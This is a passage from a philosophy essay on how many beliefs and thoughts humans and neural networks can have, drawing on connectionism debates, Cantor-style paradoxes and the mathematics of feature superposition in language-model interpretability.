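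One repair is to count people as believing whatever follows quickly from a representation they have stored, but Schwitzgebel objects that this gives them too many beliefs. For example, a whole number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a moment, but before doing the sum, most people are only disposed to believe it and don't yet believe it.

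Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid this problem by holding that a person literally believes only what they have stored, and that everything else is something they could infer. Someone who has stored that there are eight planets might not believe that there are fewer than 127 until somebody asks. This gives the right answer about 112, but it means that Cynthia has only finitely many beliefs and that Dennett's audience had no belief about zebras and overcoats. A representationalist who wants to keep those beliefs could instead say that a person tacitly believes whatever they would affirm without noticeably having to work it out. This criterion is vague, but Schwitzgebel allows that the distinction between believing and being disposed to believe may be vague too.

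Contradictory beliefs seem to make the problem worse. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, and the derivation is short. Suppose Cynthia has stored both that the shop is open and that it isn't. From the first belief it follows that either the shop is open or snails can fly. The second belief rules out the first option, so snails can fly. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, thinks it likely that each of us has at least one pair of contradictory beliefs. If he is right, and if we tacitly believe whatever we could quickly derive from our stored beliefs, then everyone tacitly believes everything.

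One reply is that people don't keep all their beliefs in one place. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street and a certain railroad were parallel, but also that one of them ran north–south and the other east–west. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain such cases by supposing that the mind has several separate stores, which it consults on different occasions. If each derivation draws on only one store, it can't combine contradictory beliefs from different stores. This doesn't help if both beliefs are in the same store, but a simpler reply is that a theory of tacit belief need only count the derivations that the person's mind is apt to make, not everything that follows logically. Nobody infers that snails can fly from contradictory beliefs about opening hours. This objection seems to me the weakest of Schwitzgebel's.

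Schwitzgebel's last objection is that nobody can tell which beliefs are core. Cynthia might store the belief that there is beer in the fridge and leave the belief that there is Lucky Lager in it tacit, or the reverse. She might also store both, or store neither and derive both from something else. Schwitzgebel considers comparing how quickly she answers questions about each, or looking for activity in brain regions associated with inference. He doubts that either would work, because understanding the question also takes time and those regions could be active for many reasons.

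Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are more hopeful that timing can help distinguish stored beliefs from inferred ones. Other things being equal, inferring something should take longer than retrieving it, so people should agree that there are eight planets faster than they agree that there are fewer than 127. Card-sorting experiments suggest that timing can reveal how people represent something. People pick out the spades and clubs faster and with fewer mistakes than they pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. But other things are often not equal, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that remembering an old password may take longer than working out whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush.

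Researchers have more options with an artificial network, because they can change its weights and question it again. If a network derives its belief that there is beer in the fridge from a stored belief about Lucky Lager, then removing the stored belief should remove both. If it stores the two separately, removing one should leave the other. This test works only if researchers can find a stored belief in the weights and remove it.

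### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P*, argues that separately stored beliefs fit poorly with deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Mandelbaum replied in the comments that deep learning does seem to be at odds with a language of thought, but that he doesn't think deep learning is a model of the human mind. That may be a good defense of a theory about people, but it doesn't support applying the theory to neural networks.

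*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a very small network, Network A, trained to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. Ten were true, including "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, including "Cats have fins". Each proposition was coded as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, there are 16 × 4 + 4 = 68 connection weights. There are also five biases, which are constants added to the inputs of the hidden and output units. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

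Older models of memory often gave each proposition its own node, linked to the concepts involved. A researcher could delete the node for "Cats have paws" without changing anything else. Ramsey and colleagues argue that Network A has no separate part for each proposition. Every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each weight affects the answers about many propositions. They then trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no part of it corresponded to the extra proposition.

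The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks that begin training with different random weights usually end with different weights, even if they learn the same things. Unless both networks started from the same weights, some of the differences between them were not caused by learning about fish eggs. The point about Network A doesn't depend on this comparison, since it concerns only how that network produces its answers.

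Ramsey and colleagues think this matters because common-sense psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete: a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can affect what the person does while another stays idle. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief is enough to show him that the butler's story is false. When he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume that there is a fact about whether he relied on the first belief, the second or both. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition was responsible for an answer from Network A.

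They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, there are no such things as beliefs, but they take no position on whether it does. This conclusion is more drastic than that of the finite-dictionary argument. If every attitude needs its own discrete state and a network has no such states, then the network has no attitudes, however many features it has. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, instead treats the difficulty of saying which representation caused an action as a reason to reject representationalism and keep beliefs.

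Language models now handle thousands of propositions, though some critics, including Dennett, doubted that networks like Network A ever could. Network A also went beyond its training, which other critics had said such networks could not do. It was trained on sixteen of the 21 possible combinations of three animals and seven attributes, and Ramsey and colleagues report that it answered correctly on two of the other five, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. It therefore gave right answers about at least eighteen propositions, without anyone having to store the extra two.

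### Where a separate belief might be

In the most interesting objections, critics accept the networks as they are and look for discrete beliefs elsewhere. A computer may scatter the parts of one sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the rest. Perhaps Network A also has a hidden code of this kind. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics must show that it is likely.

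Later interpretability research slightly supports the critics. The Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet shows that a network can have a meaningful feature that nobody would find by inspecting its units one by one. However, that feature represents a concept in the activations, not a stored proposition that someone could delete from the weights.

Garrison Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested looking for beliefs in the activations of the hidden units. Each proposition produces its own pattern across the four units, such as (21, 75, 73, 12) for "Dogs have fur", and each pattern can be treated as a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it before today. A network has only one pattern of activation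 at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while that proposition is its input.

This is a good reply to the claim that the patterns are standing beliefs, but they could still be occurrent attitudes, which come and go in this way. However, a distinctive pattern isn't enough for belief. "Cats have fins" has its own pattern too, and the network classifies it as false. The pattern shows which proposition the network is processing, and the output shows whether the network accepts it.

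Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed that a standing belief is the network's disposition to produce the activation pattern for that belief, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when dry. The disposition lasts as long as the weights do. Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions aren't discrete in the relevant sense, because the same weights underlie all of them. One disposition therefore can't be active while another is inactive, and nothing in the network corresponds to Clouseau's relying on his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train.

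Part of the trouble is that Network A just takes in one proposition and produces one verdict, with no steps in between at which one belief could lead to another. A language model that writes out its reasoning can mention the hotel without mentioning the train. Changing the sentence about the hotel might then change the verdict. This wouldn't make the model's stored beliefs discrete, but it would let one occurrent thought affect the verdict when another was absent.

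The proposal also needs a limit on which dispositions count as beliefs. Network A's sixteen input units can receive 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different strings of ones and zeros, and the network produces an output for each, although nearly all are meaningless in its code. Producing a high output for a meaningless string is not a belief. As with 112 and divisibility by 3, a disposition to give an answer isn't enough. A dispositionalist would look for a wider pattern, such as using the same information to answer other questions.

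### What is left of the first premise

The first premise of the finite-dictionary argument is that each attitude requires a distinct internal state. If that means a distinct stored item, the premise is false on any view where derivation or disposition is enough for belief. Cynthia can have infinitely many beliefs about her beer because she has stored one sentence and can compare numbers. A dispositionalist can likewise say that a network has infinitely many beliefs even if its weights store no proposition separately. Someone who agrees with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum that people believe only what they have stored can keep the premise, but has to deny that Cynthia's beliefs are infinite.

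Neither derivation nor disposition reduces the number of states needed for occurrent attitudes. When Cynthia actually thinks that there are fewer than 101 bottles, she must be in a different internal state than when she thinks that there are fewer than 102, or she would be having the same thought both times. A system that could have every thought in the series would need a different state for each.

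## Cantor-style arguments that thoughts outnumber physical states

A bigger brain with more states would get further through Cynthia's series of thoughts about her beer. But some philosophers have argued that no increase in size could give every thought its own physical state, even if there were infinitely many such states. Most of these arguments use a theorem about sets that Georg Cantor proved in 1891.

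### More sets than members

By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members. For example, a machine might have three states: red, amber and green. Each state can be in a subset or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 subsets: the empty set, three sets of one state, three sets of two, and the set of all three. If a proposition is a set of possibilities, these subsets are the eight propositions about which state the machine is in. The set containing red and amber, for instance, is the proposition that the machine is in red or amber.

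Suppose an engineer wants the machine to represent each of these propositions by being in a particular state. One attempt might go like this:

| State | Proposition that the machine represents in that state | True in that state? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | It is in red or amber | Yes |
| Amber | It is in green | No |
| Green | It is in none of the three states | No |

Five propositions remain. Cantor found a way to identify one of them by collecting the states with "No" in the last column. Here those states are amber and green, and the proposition that the machine is in amber or green is missing from the table.

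The recipe works for any table. Let D be the proposition that the machine is in one of the "No" states, and suppose that the machine represents D when it is in some state s. If D is true in s, then s is a "No" state, so the proposition the machine represents in s, which is D, is false. If D is false in s, then s is a "No" state, so D is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so D is not in the table. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also holds for infinite sets.

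In this example, D is the proposition that whatever the machine now represents is false. It is closely related to the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "this sentence is false".

### Kaplan's paradox and Lewis's reply

David Kaplan (1995), in *A Problem in Possible Worlds Semantics*, turned Cantor's theorem against the theory of possible worlds. Lindström (2003), in *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, sets out the argument step by step. Slightly shortened, it has four premises:

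1. There is a set of all possible worlds.
2. For every set of worlds, there is a proposition that is true in exactly those worlds.
3. For every proposition, there is a possible world in which a given person, at a given time, thinks that proposition and nothing else.
4. These worlds are all different, since nobody can have two different thoughts as their only thought.

The third and fourth premises imply that there are at least as many worlds as propositions. The second implies that there are at least as many propositions as sets of worlds. Together, they imply that there are at least as many worlds as sets of worlds, which contradicts Cantor's theorem.

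The earlier example of the rain, the shop and the bus had eight worlds and 256 propositions. For each proposition to be Maria's only thought in a different world, there would have to be at least 256 worlds. Adding worlds doesn't solve the problem, because the number of propositions always grows faster. If we count Maria's thought as a further respect in which worlds can differ, there are 8 × 256 = 2,048 worlds, but those worlds form 2²⁰⁴⁸ sets, each of which is a proposition she could think.

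David Lewis rejected the third premise in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). He held that only a tiny minority of sets of worlds can be the content of anyone's thought. His functionalism provides a reason, because on that view a state has a content only if its functional role gives it that content. If a coin toss decided whether each possible world went into a set, the set would almost certainly be a jumble. Nothing anyone could perceive would indicate that the actual world belonged to it, and no behavior would make more sense for someone who believed that it did than for someone who believed that the actual world belonged to a slightly different jumble. So no state could have a functional role that gave it this content.

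### A simple thought that nobody can have alone

The reply would be easy to accept if it only had to exclude jumbles. But suppose Maria has just one thought at noon, that nothing she thinks at noon is true. If the thought is true, then nothing she thinks at noon is true, including this thought. If it is false, then something she thinks at noon is true, and that must be this thought, since she has no others. Either way there is a contradiction, so this can't be her only thought at noon.

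The restriction is strange. Maria can have this thought about noon at eleven, and Ahmed can have it about her at noon. She can have it at noon too if she also thinks something true, such as that it is raining, because the first thought is then false. But she can't have it at noon if it is her only thought, and the reason doesn't seem to be that it lacks a functional role.

Lindström shows that the contradiction follows from ordinary principles of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, without any assumption about how many worlds or propositions there are. Uzquiano (2018), in *Cantorian Counterexamples and the Limits of Thought*, likewise points out that the negation of the third premise, Kaplan's principle, is a theorem of a simple deductive system. Bacon and Uzquiano (2018), in *Some results on the limits of thought*, generalize arguments by Arthur Prior and Dmitry Mirimanoff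 to prove further limits on what anyone can think. These results support Lewis's verdict on the third premise, and Bueno, Menzel and Zalta (2014), in *Worlds and Propositions Set Free*, conclude that there was never a genuine paradox. But the results weaken Lewis's explanation, because logic excludes some thoughts that are easy to describe.

Whittle (2009), in *Epistemically Possible Worlds and Propositions*, makes a similar point about assertion. Lewis doesn't seem to have noticed that one can construct a specific proposition that nobody could assert on its own, roughly that the only proposition being asserted here and now is false. An English sentence seems to say exactly this, so a defender of Lewis has to explain why nobody can use that sentence to assert the proposition. Whittle answers that any language in which people can talk about truth has sentences that seem to say something but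 don't. For example, suppose Nixon's only statement about Watergate is that everything Dean says about it is true, and Dean's only statement about it is that everything Nixon says about it is untrue. Neither sentence is odd by itself, but there is no consistent way to call each of them true or false.

Other solutions also have drawbacks. Lindström keeps Kaplan's principle by restricting "all propositions" to those available in the speaker's context. Maria's thought can then be about every available proposition without being one of them, but it also isn't about absolutely everything she thinks. *Higher-order free logic and the Prior-Kaplan paradox* (Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano, 2016) explores a logic that restricts the inference from "every proposition is like this" to "this proposition is like this", and examines the consequences of giving up such a basic inference.

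A similar problem arises if propositions are treated as sentence-like structures instead of sets of worlds. For any set of propositions, there is the proposition that every proposition belongs to that set. Different sets yield different propositions, so there would be at least as many propositions as sets of propositions, which again contradicts Cantor's theorem. The usual remedy is to sort propositions into levels and allow each to be about lower levels only. Whittle objects that nobody could then make a claim about all propositions at once, such as that whatever people know is true.

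A third option is to keep the worlds but distinguish more of them. Whittle considers epistemically possible worlds, which are ways the world might be for all anyone could know by pure reasoning. Water isn't H₂O in some of them, although most philosophers think water couldn't have been anything else. This allows for finer contents, but Lewis's reply no longer works. Each proposition P has a matching hypothesis, that somebody is wondering about P and nothing else and has proved nothing by pure reasoning. If pure reasoning can't refute this hypothesis, then it is true in some epistemically possible world. If pure reasoning can refute it, then in some world somebody proves it false and proves nothing else. Either way, P has a world of its own, so there are too many worlds. Whittle concludes that any consistent account must exclude some ways the world might be for all anyone could ever know.

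*The Hyperintensional Variant of Kaplan's Paradox* discusses the same problem for theories that add impossible worlds, and recommends explaining propositions without worlds. So a functionalist can choose fine-grained contents over coarse-grained ones, but this doesn't make every proposition thinkable.

### A thought for every selection of physical states

Bailey and Rasmussen (2020) ask what thoughts could depend on in *How to Build a Thought*, and derive from some plausible axioms the theorem that thoughts cannot come deterministically from purely "thoughtless" states. They argue that rejecting any one of the axioms has other dramatic consequences.

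Pruss (2025), in *On Rasmussen and Bailey's "How to build a thought"*, improves the theorem in several ways. Pruss uses the word "base" for the sort of thing a thought might depend on, such as a physical property or a type of physical fact. A base may obtain in some possible worlds and not in others. The argument uses four claims:

1. Independence: for any selection of bases, there is a possible world in which somebody thinks that exactly one of them obtains, and nobody thinks this about any other selection.
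2. Comprehension: for any condition that at least one base meets, there is a selection of all the bases that meet it.
3. Plurality: there are at least two bases.
4. Basing: necessarily, if somebody thinks that exactly one of a selection of bases obtains, then some single base obtains that guarantees this thought.

Pruss proves that if the first three are true, the fourth is false. (The proof also assumes S5, a standard modal logic in which what is possible doesn't vary between worlds.) By Independence, for any selection of bases there is a possible world where someone has the thought about that selection and nobody has the thought about any other. By Basing, some base in that world guarantees the thought. The same base can't guarantee the thought about a second selection, because nobody in that world has that thought. Each selection therefore has its own base. But three bases make seven nonempty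 selections, and Cantor's method finds a selection without a base for any number of bases above one, finite or infinite.

Bailey and Rasmussen's version used the thought that at least one of the selection exists. Pruss changed "at least one" to "exactly one" because someone who thinks that at least one male dog exists may automatically think that at least one dog exists, in which case the two thoughts aren't independent.

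Independence is the easiest claim for a materialist to reject. Pruss accepts that a materialist could deny that anyone can think about certain selections. Bernhardt David, commenting on Pruss's post, finds it arbitrary that some thoughts of a single type should be possible and others not. For any one thinker, the limit isn't arbitrary, because a thinker with limited memory can't tell apart selections that take more memory to specify than it has. Independence requires only that each thought be possible for some possible thinker, and a bigger thinker is always possible. But bigger thinkers have more physical states, which create more selections to think about, just as adding worlds gave Maria more propositions.

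The philosopher Brian Cutter raised another objection in the same discussion. If bases include mental properties as well as physical ones, the theorem implies that some thoughts don't follow from any mental property. But anyone who thinks that exactly one of a selection obtains has the mental property of thinking exactly that, so at least one of the first three claims must be false. Pruss agrees that at least one fails for mental properties, but suggests that Comprehension and Independence are more plausible for physical states. The argument against materialism could then still work, but it would depend on the assumption that physical states can be freely selected and thought about in a way that thoughts can't. Someone who accepts that some selections of thoughts are unthinkable has less reason to be surprised that some selections of physical states are too.

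Pruss himself raises the objection that matters most for neural networks. Basing requires a single base for each thought, but a thought might depend on several bases together, since nobody can think with only one neuron. If any nonempty selection of bases can support a thought, three bases can support seven thoughts, and there are no longer too few bases. Pruss suggests that the materialist's opponent could reply by appealing to a view many physicalists hold, that any things whatever make up a larger thing. A thought that depends on several bases would then plausibly depend on the larger thing they make up. If these larger things are also bases, the proof applies to the enlarged list.

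The same response doesn't work for features. The second premise of the finite-dictionary argument also requires a single feature for each attitude, but a combination of features is usually not another feature in the dictionary. So if networks can combine features in suitable ways, the objection from many states together succeeds against that argument, whether or not it succeeds against Bailey and Rasmussen.

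### The largest number anyone can think of

Porpora (2013), in *How many thoughts are there?*, gives a simpler argument against materialism that uses whole numbers instead of sets. He argues that a person could think infinitely many thoughts, which is more than finitely many physical states could account for. He is responding to the physicist Max Tegmark, who has argued that if the universe is infinite, each of us has an exact duplicate, the nearest within about 10 to the power 10¹¹⁵ metres. A region as large as the one we can observe has only finitely many possible physical states, so in an infinite universe they must repeat. Porpora disputes Tegmark's assumption that a person's physical duplicate would also have the same thoughts.

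Suppose only finitely many thoughts are possible. Then people can think of only finitely many whole numbers, and one of these, N, is the largest. But anyone who can think of N can think of N + 1. So there is no largest thinkable number, and infinitely many thoughts are possible.

Curtis (2015), in *On There Being Infinitely Many Thinkable Thoughts*, finds two faults in this proof. First, its phrase "the largest thinkable integer" is suspiciously like the one in Berry's paradox, "the least integer that cannot be referred to in fewer than one-hundred syllables". The Berry phrase has fewer than a hundred syllables, so any number it referred to wouldn't fit the description. Second, Curtis constructs a parallel proof about the largest number that anyone on Earth will ever think of, which would show that people will think infinitely many thoughts before the Earth is destroyed, though there isn't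 enough time for that. Porpora disputes the parallel and holds that only Curtis's version goes wrong in this way.

Curtis's other objection is stronger. It involves an endless row of locked rooms with one person in each. The person in the first room thinks that 1 is odd. The others are exact physical duplicates of one another, and each thinks, "One plus the number my left-hand neighbor is thinking of is odd." If a thought's identity depends partly on what it is about, the second person thinks that 2 is odd, the third that 3 is odd, and so on forever. There are then infinitely many thoughts but only two types of physical state. Materialists need not worry about this, because the differences between the thoughts come from the people's surroundings.

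To threaten materialism, Porpora must count thoughts by what is in the thinker's head, which philosophers call narrow content. By that standard, all the people after the first have the same thought. But then someone who thinks of N only as "the largest thinkable integer" isn't thinking of any particular number, and adding one to the description doesn't produce a thought about a larger number. The eight-digit calculator illustrates the general point without these puzzles about reference, since it can't display one more than its largest number.

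Porpora also appeals to implicit beliefs, such as the endless further beliefs that seem to come with believing that there are eight planets. Curtis replies that an implicit belief is one we would agree to if we considered it, and if Tegmark is right, some of these propositions are physically impossible for us to consider. But a materialist can accept all the implicit beliefs and still explain them, since Cynthia's infinitely many implicit beliefs could all depend on a single physical state of her brain. Materialism implies that two people in the same total physical state and the same surroundings have the same beliefs, but it doesn't limit how many beliefs one state can support.

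### A machine with S states

The finite case needs no assumptions about possible worlds or materialism. A machine with S distinguishable states has 2^S sets of those states, and each set corresponds to a proposition about which state the machine is in. Since 2^S is always greater than S, the machine can't have a separate state for each of these propositions. Adding states doesn't help because each new state doubles the number of propositions, from eight with three states to sixteen with four.

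The three-state machine could still distinguish all the propositions if it believed many at once, like Maria with her eight worlds. In red, for instance, it could believe all four propositions that are true in red. A machine has too few states if it must think each proposition alone, in a different state for each.

This limit applies to both people and artificial networks, provided that a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states. Most of the propositions that any thinker is unable to think are jumbles like the ones Lewis excluded, which nobody would want to think. The limit does not depend on features. Ten on-off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ propositions about which setting they are in, a number with 309 digits. If each unit is a feature, the finite-dictionary argument limits the network to ten separate thoughts, while Cantor's theorem is consistent with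 as many as 1,024.

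## How many features a layer can hold

The third premise of the finite-dictionary argument is that a network has a finite number of features, n. If each feature needed its own unit, as in the example of the ten on-off units, a layer with 10,000 dimensions could hold at most 10,000 features. Superposition removes this limit, so the number depends on how much the features' directions may overlap, how many features are active at once, and how the rest of the network has to use them.

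### Five directions in a plane

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory of superposition, which starts from a short equation:

h = Wf

Here f is a list of n feature values, most of them zero at any moment, and h is the layer's activation state, a list of m numbers. The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, so h is the weighted sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ. This formula is a hypothesis about the network itself. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction has a similar form, but the directions in its feature dictionary are only estimates.

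The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their inner product, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31. All other pairs have an overlap of −0.81.

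The simplest way to read a feature from h is to take the overlap of h with that feature's direction. If each active feature has a value of 1, the readings are:

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

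When only feature 1 is active, ignoring every reading below 0.5 gives the right answer. The same rule works when features 1 and 2 are both active, although each reading is 1.31 instead of 1. Levine calls the extra 0.31 "interference". The rule fails when features 1 and 3 are active, because the highest reading belongs to feature 2, which is inactive. If features can take any positive value, no rule can distinguish this case from feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62, because both produce exactly the same activation state.

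Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Features of language are plausibly sparse, since most passages are unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge, and most passages about the bridge are unrelated to Rwanda.

A unit can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of a two-unit layer that represents two features as perpendicular directions. If both directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, each unit responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap and there are no more features than dimensions.

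### The minimum overlap

When a layer has more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap, ignoring signs, among n directions in m dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, and directions 120 degrees apart achieve it. For five directions, the bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap in the best arrangement is 0.81. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that directions can reach the bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, which is impossible for many combinations of n and m.

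In the running example, with about 34 million directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 0.01. This is a mild requirement, since two directions with that overlap are 89.4 degrees apart. Adding more directions to the dictionary barely changes the bound, which never rises above 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions.

The bound gives only a minimum, so it doesn't guarantee that this many directions can fit with overlaps this small. To get a guarantee, one can fix the largest overlap ε that the network can tolerate and ask how many directions fit in m dimensions. Levine cites the classical result that this number grows at least as fast as e^(cε²m), for some constant c. For example, a standard calculation with random directions shows that at least about 72 billion directions fit in 10,000 dimensions with no overlap above 0.1, and doubling the number of dimensions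 squares that figure.

Near-minimal interference is not evidence that a network has learned an efficient arrangement, because random directions also achieve it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured the average squared interference under the best linear readout. Random directions came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum. The 40 published matrices it examined, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from layers of a language model, were 0.55% to 20% above the minimum. Sparse autoencoders trained on a network with random weights were within 0.65% of it. The extra interference therefore seems to come from what the trained networks had learned, not from the process of fitting a dictionary.

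### What it takes to read the features back

A layer might contain information about a feature in a form that the next layer can't use. This matters on a functionalist view, because a feature that no later part of the network can respond to has no functional role. A layer's capacity therefore depends on the decoder, the procedure that recovers feature values from h.

Shi and colleagues show this with two features in a single dimension. Feature 1 has the direction +1 and feature 2 has the direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise off. One decoder treats a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. It fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and h is zero. If p is 1%, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder accounts for 99% of the variance in each feature. A linear decoder, which can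 only scale h and add a constant, never accounts for more than half of the variance, however rare the features are. Whether this dimension holds two features therefore depends on the decoder.

For larger layers, the important quantity is k, the number of features active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of up to k active features out of n with small error. They proved that a width proportional to k² log n is enough and that one proportional to (k²/log k) × log(n/k) is necessary.

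Sparse optimisation needs a much smaller width. For each activation state, it searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that reproduce the state, rather than applying one fixed formula to every state. If k of the n features are active and the feature directions are suitable, such as random ones, this recovers the feature values exactly in a width proportional to k log(n/k). The required width therefore grows roughly in proportion to k rather than k².

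These formulas leave out constant factors, but setting each constant to 1 gives a sense of scale. In the running example, with 100 active features out of 34 million, a linear readout needs at least about 28,000 dimensions, and about 173,000 are enough. Sparse optimisation needs about 1,300. By these estimates, a layer of 10,000 dimensions is wide enough for sparse optimisation but too narrow for a linear readout.

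Garg and colleagues require the readout to work for every combination of k features, including combinations that never occur in practice. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare this standard with a less strict one, for features that are either on or off. Their decoder takes the overlap of h with each direction, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. With very evenly spaced directions, it identifies any set of up to about √m active features. If the active features are chosen at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n of them. In the running example, again ignoring constants, these limits are 100 and about 580 active features.

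Functional role depends on the decoder the network has. A unit in the next layer applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't carry out a search by itself. Garg and colleagues found that adding a threshold and a function of this kind to a linear readout doesn't greatly increase the number of features it can recover in the worst case. This is consistent with the example of two features in one dimension, where the decoder does well on average but always fails when both features are on.

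Under all of these results, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer for any fixed k. The third premise is still true in that only finitely many directions fit within a given tolerance. But the limit is so high that, for a layer of 10,000 dimensions, the geometry alone gives no reason to think n is near 34 million.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it already has. For example, it might combine *Australia* and *hot* into a feature that is active only when both are. This operation, a logical AND, requires more of the network than storing features does.

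Shi and colleagues report a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that shows the difference between storing features and computing with them. Storing which of N on-off features are active takes a width proportional to log N, if the number active at once is fixed. Computing is more limited. If a network's designers want to be able to set its weights to compute any ordered list of N ANDs, the weights have to contain the roughly N log N bits needed to specify that list. A layer that connects m units to m others has m² weights, so if the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, N can be at most proportional to m²/log m. For a width of 10,000, ignoring constants, that is around ten million ANDs, while the number of features the same layer could store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit when no more than two features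 are active at once.

The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any such list. A particular, regular list can require a much smaller network. If only a few of n features are active at a time, a layer designed by Hänni and colleagues makes the AND of every pair readable at once, with a width that grows roughly as the square root of n. A layer could therefore have many more readable ANDs than units.

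But Hänni and colleagues also found that some layers with random weights make all of these ANDs readable. Nobody trained such a layer to compute anything, and nothing later in the network uses the results. So being able to read "Australia and hot" from a layer's activations doesn't show that the network has a state with that functional role.

It is less clear how often training leads networks to compute in superposition. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units to replace negative values with zero in each of 100 features, leaving positive values unchanged. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task also rewarded the network for mixing the features linearly, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the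 mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got a more positive result by changing how they scored errors. When training penalised the square of each error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. When training penalised the fourth power, which gives large errors much more weight, the network spread its computation across all the features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and each unit was used by 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's units changed the output to match. This is good evidence of computation in superposition in one small network, but the result depended on a training choice that language model designers don't usually make.

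### Whether a dictionary counts the network's features

Interpretability researchers have built dictionaries of very different sizes. Templeton and colleagues published one with nearly 34 million units in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues published one with 10 million in 2025. The 2025 dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what a network's layers compute instead of reconstructing one layer's activations. Its units covered 18 layers, an average of a little over half a million per layer.

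Openly available dictionaries are usually smaller. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) puts those for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 features, with hundreds active at once. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 units on many layers of small Qwen models. For the part of each layer that moves information between words, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably when their reconstructions replaced the original activations.

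Researchers choose these sizes, so the sizes would be evidence about n only if each unit matched one feature of the network. This is doubtful for several reasons.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one unit with several more specific ones. These may reflect finer distinctions that the network makes, but splitting can also happen when there are none. Makelov and colleagues generated data from just two features and scored dictionaries by reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, the total that training minimises. A dictionary of 1,000 random directions scored better than the best dictionary of two, even though counting its units would overestimate the number of features by a factor of 500.

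Some units may also represent combinations of simpler concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With only 2,304 units, about four of them active for each direction, it accounted for 55% of the directions' variance. They interpret this as evidence that many of the original units represent such combinations.

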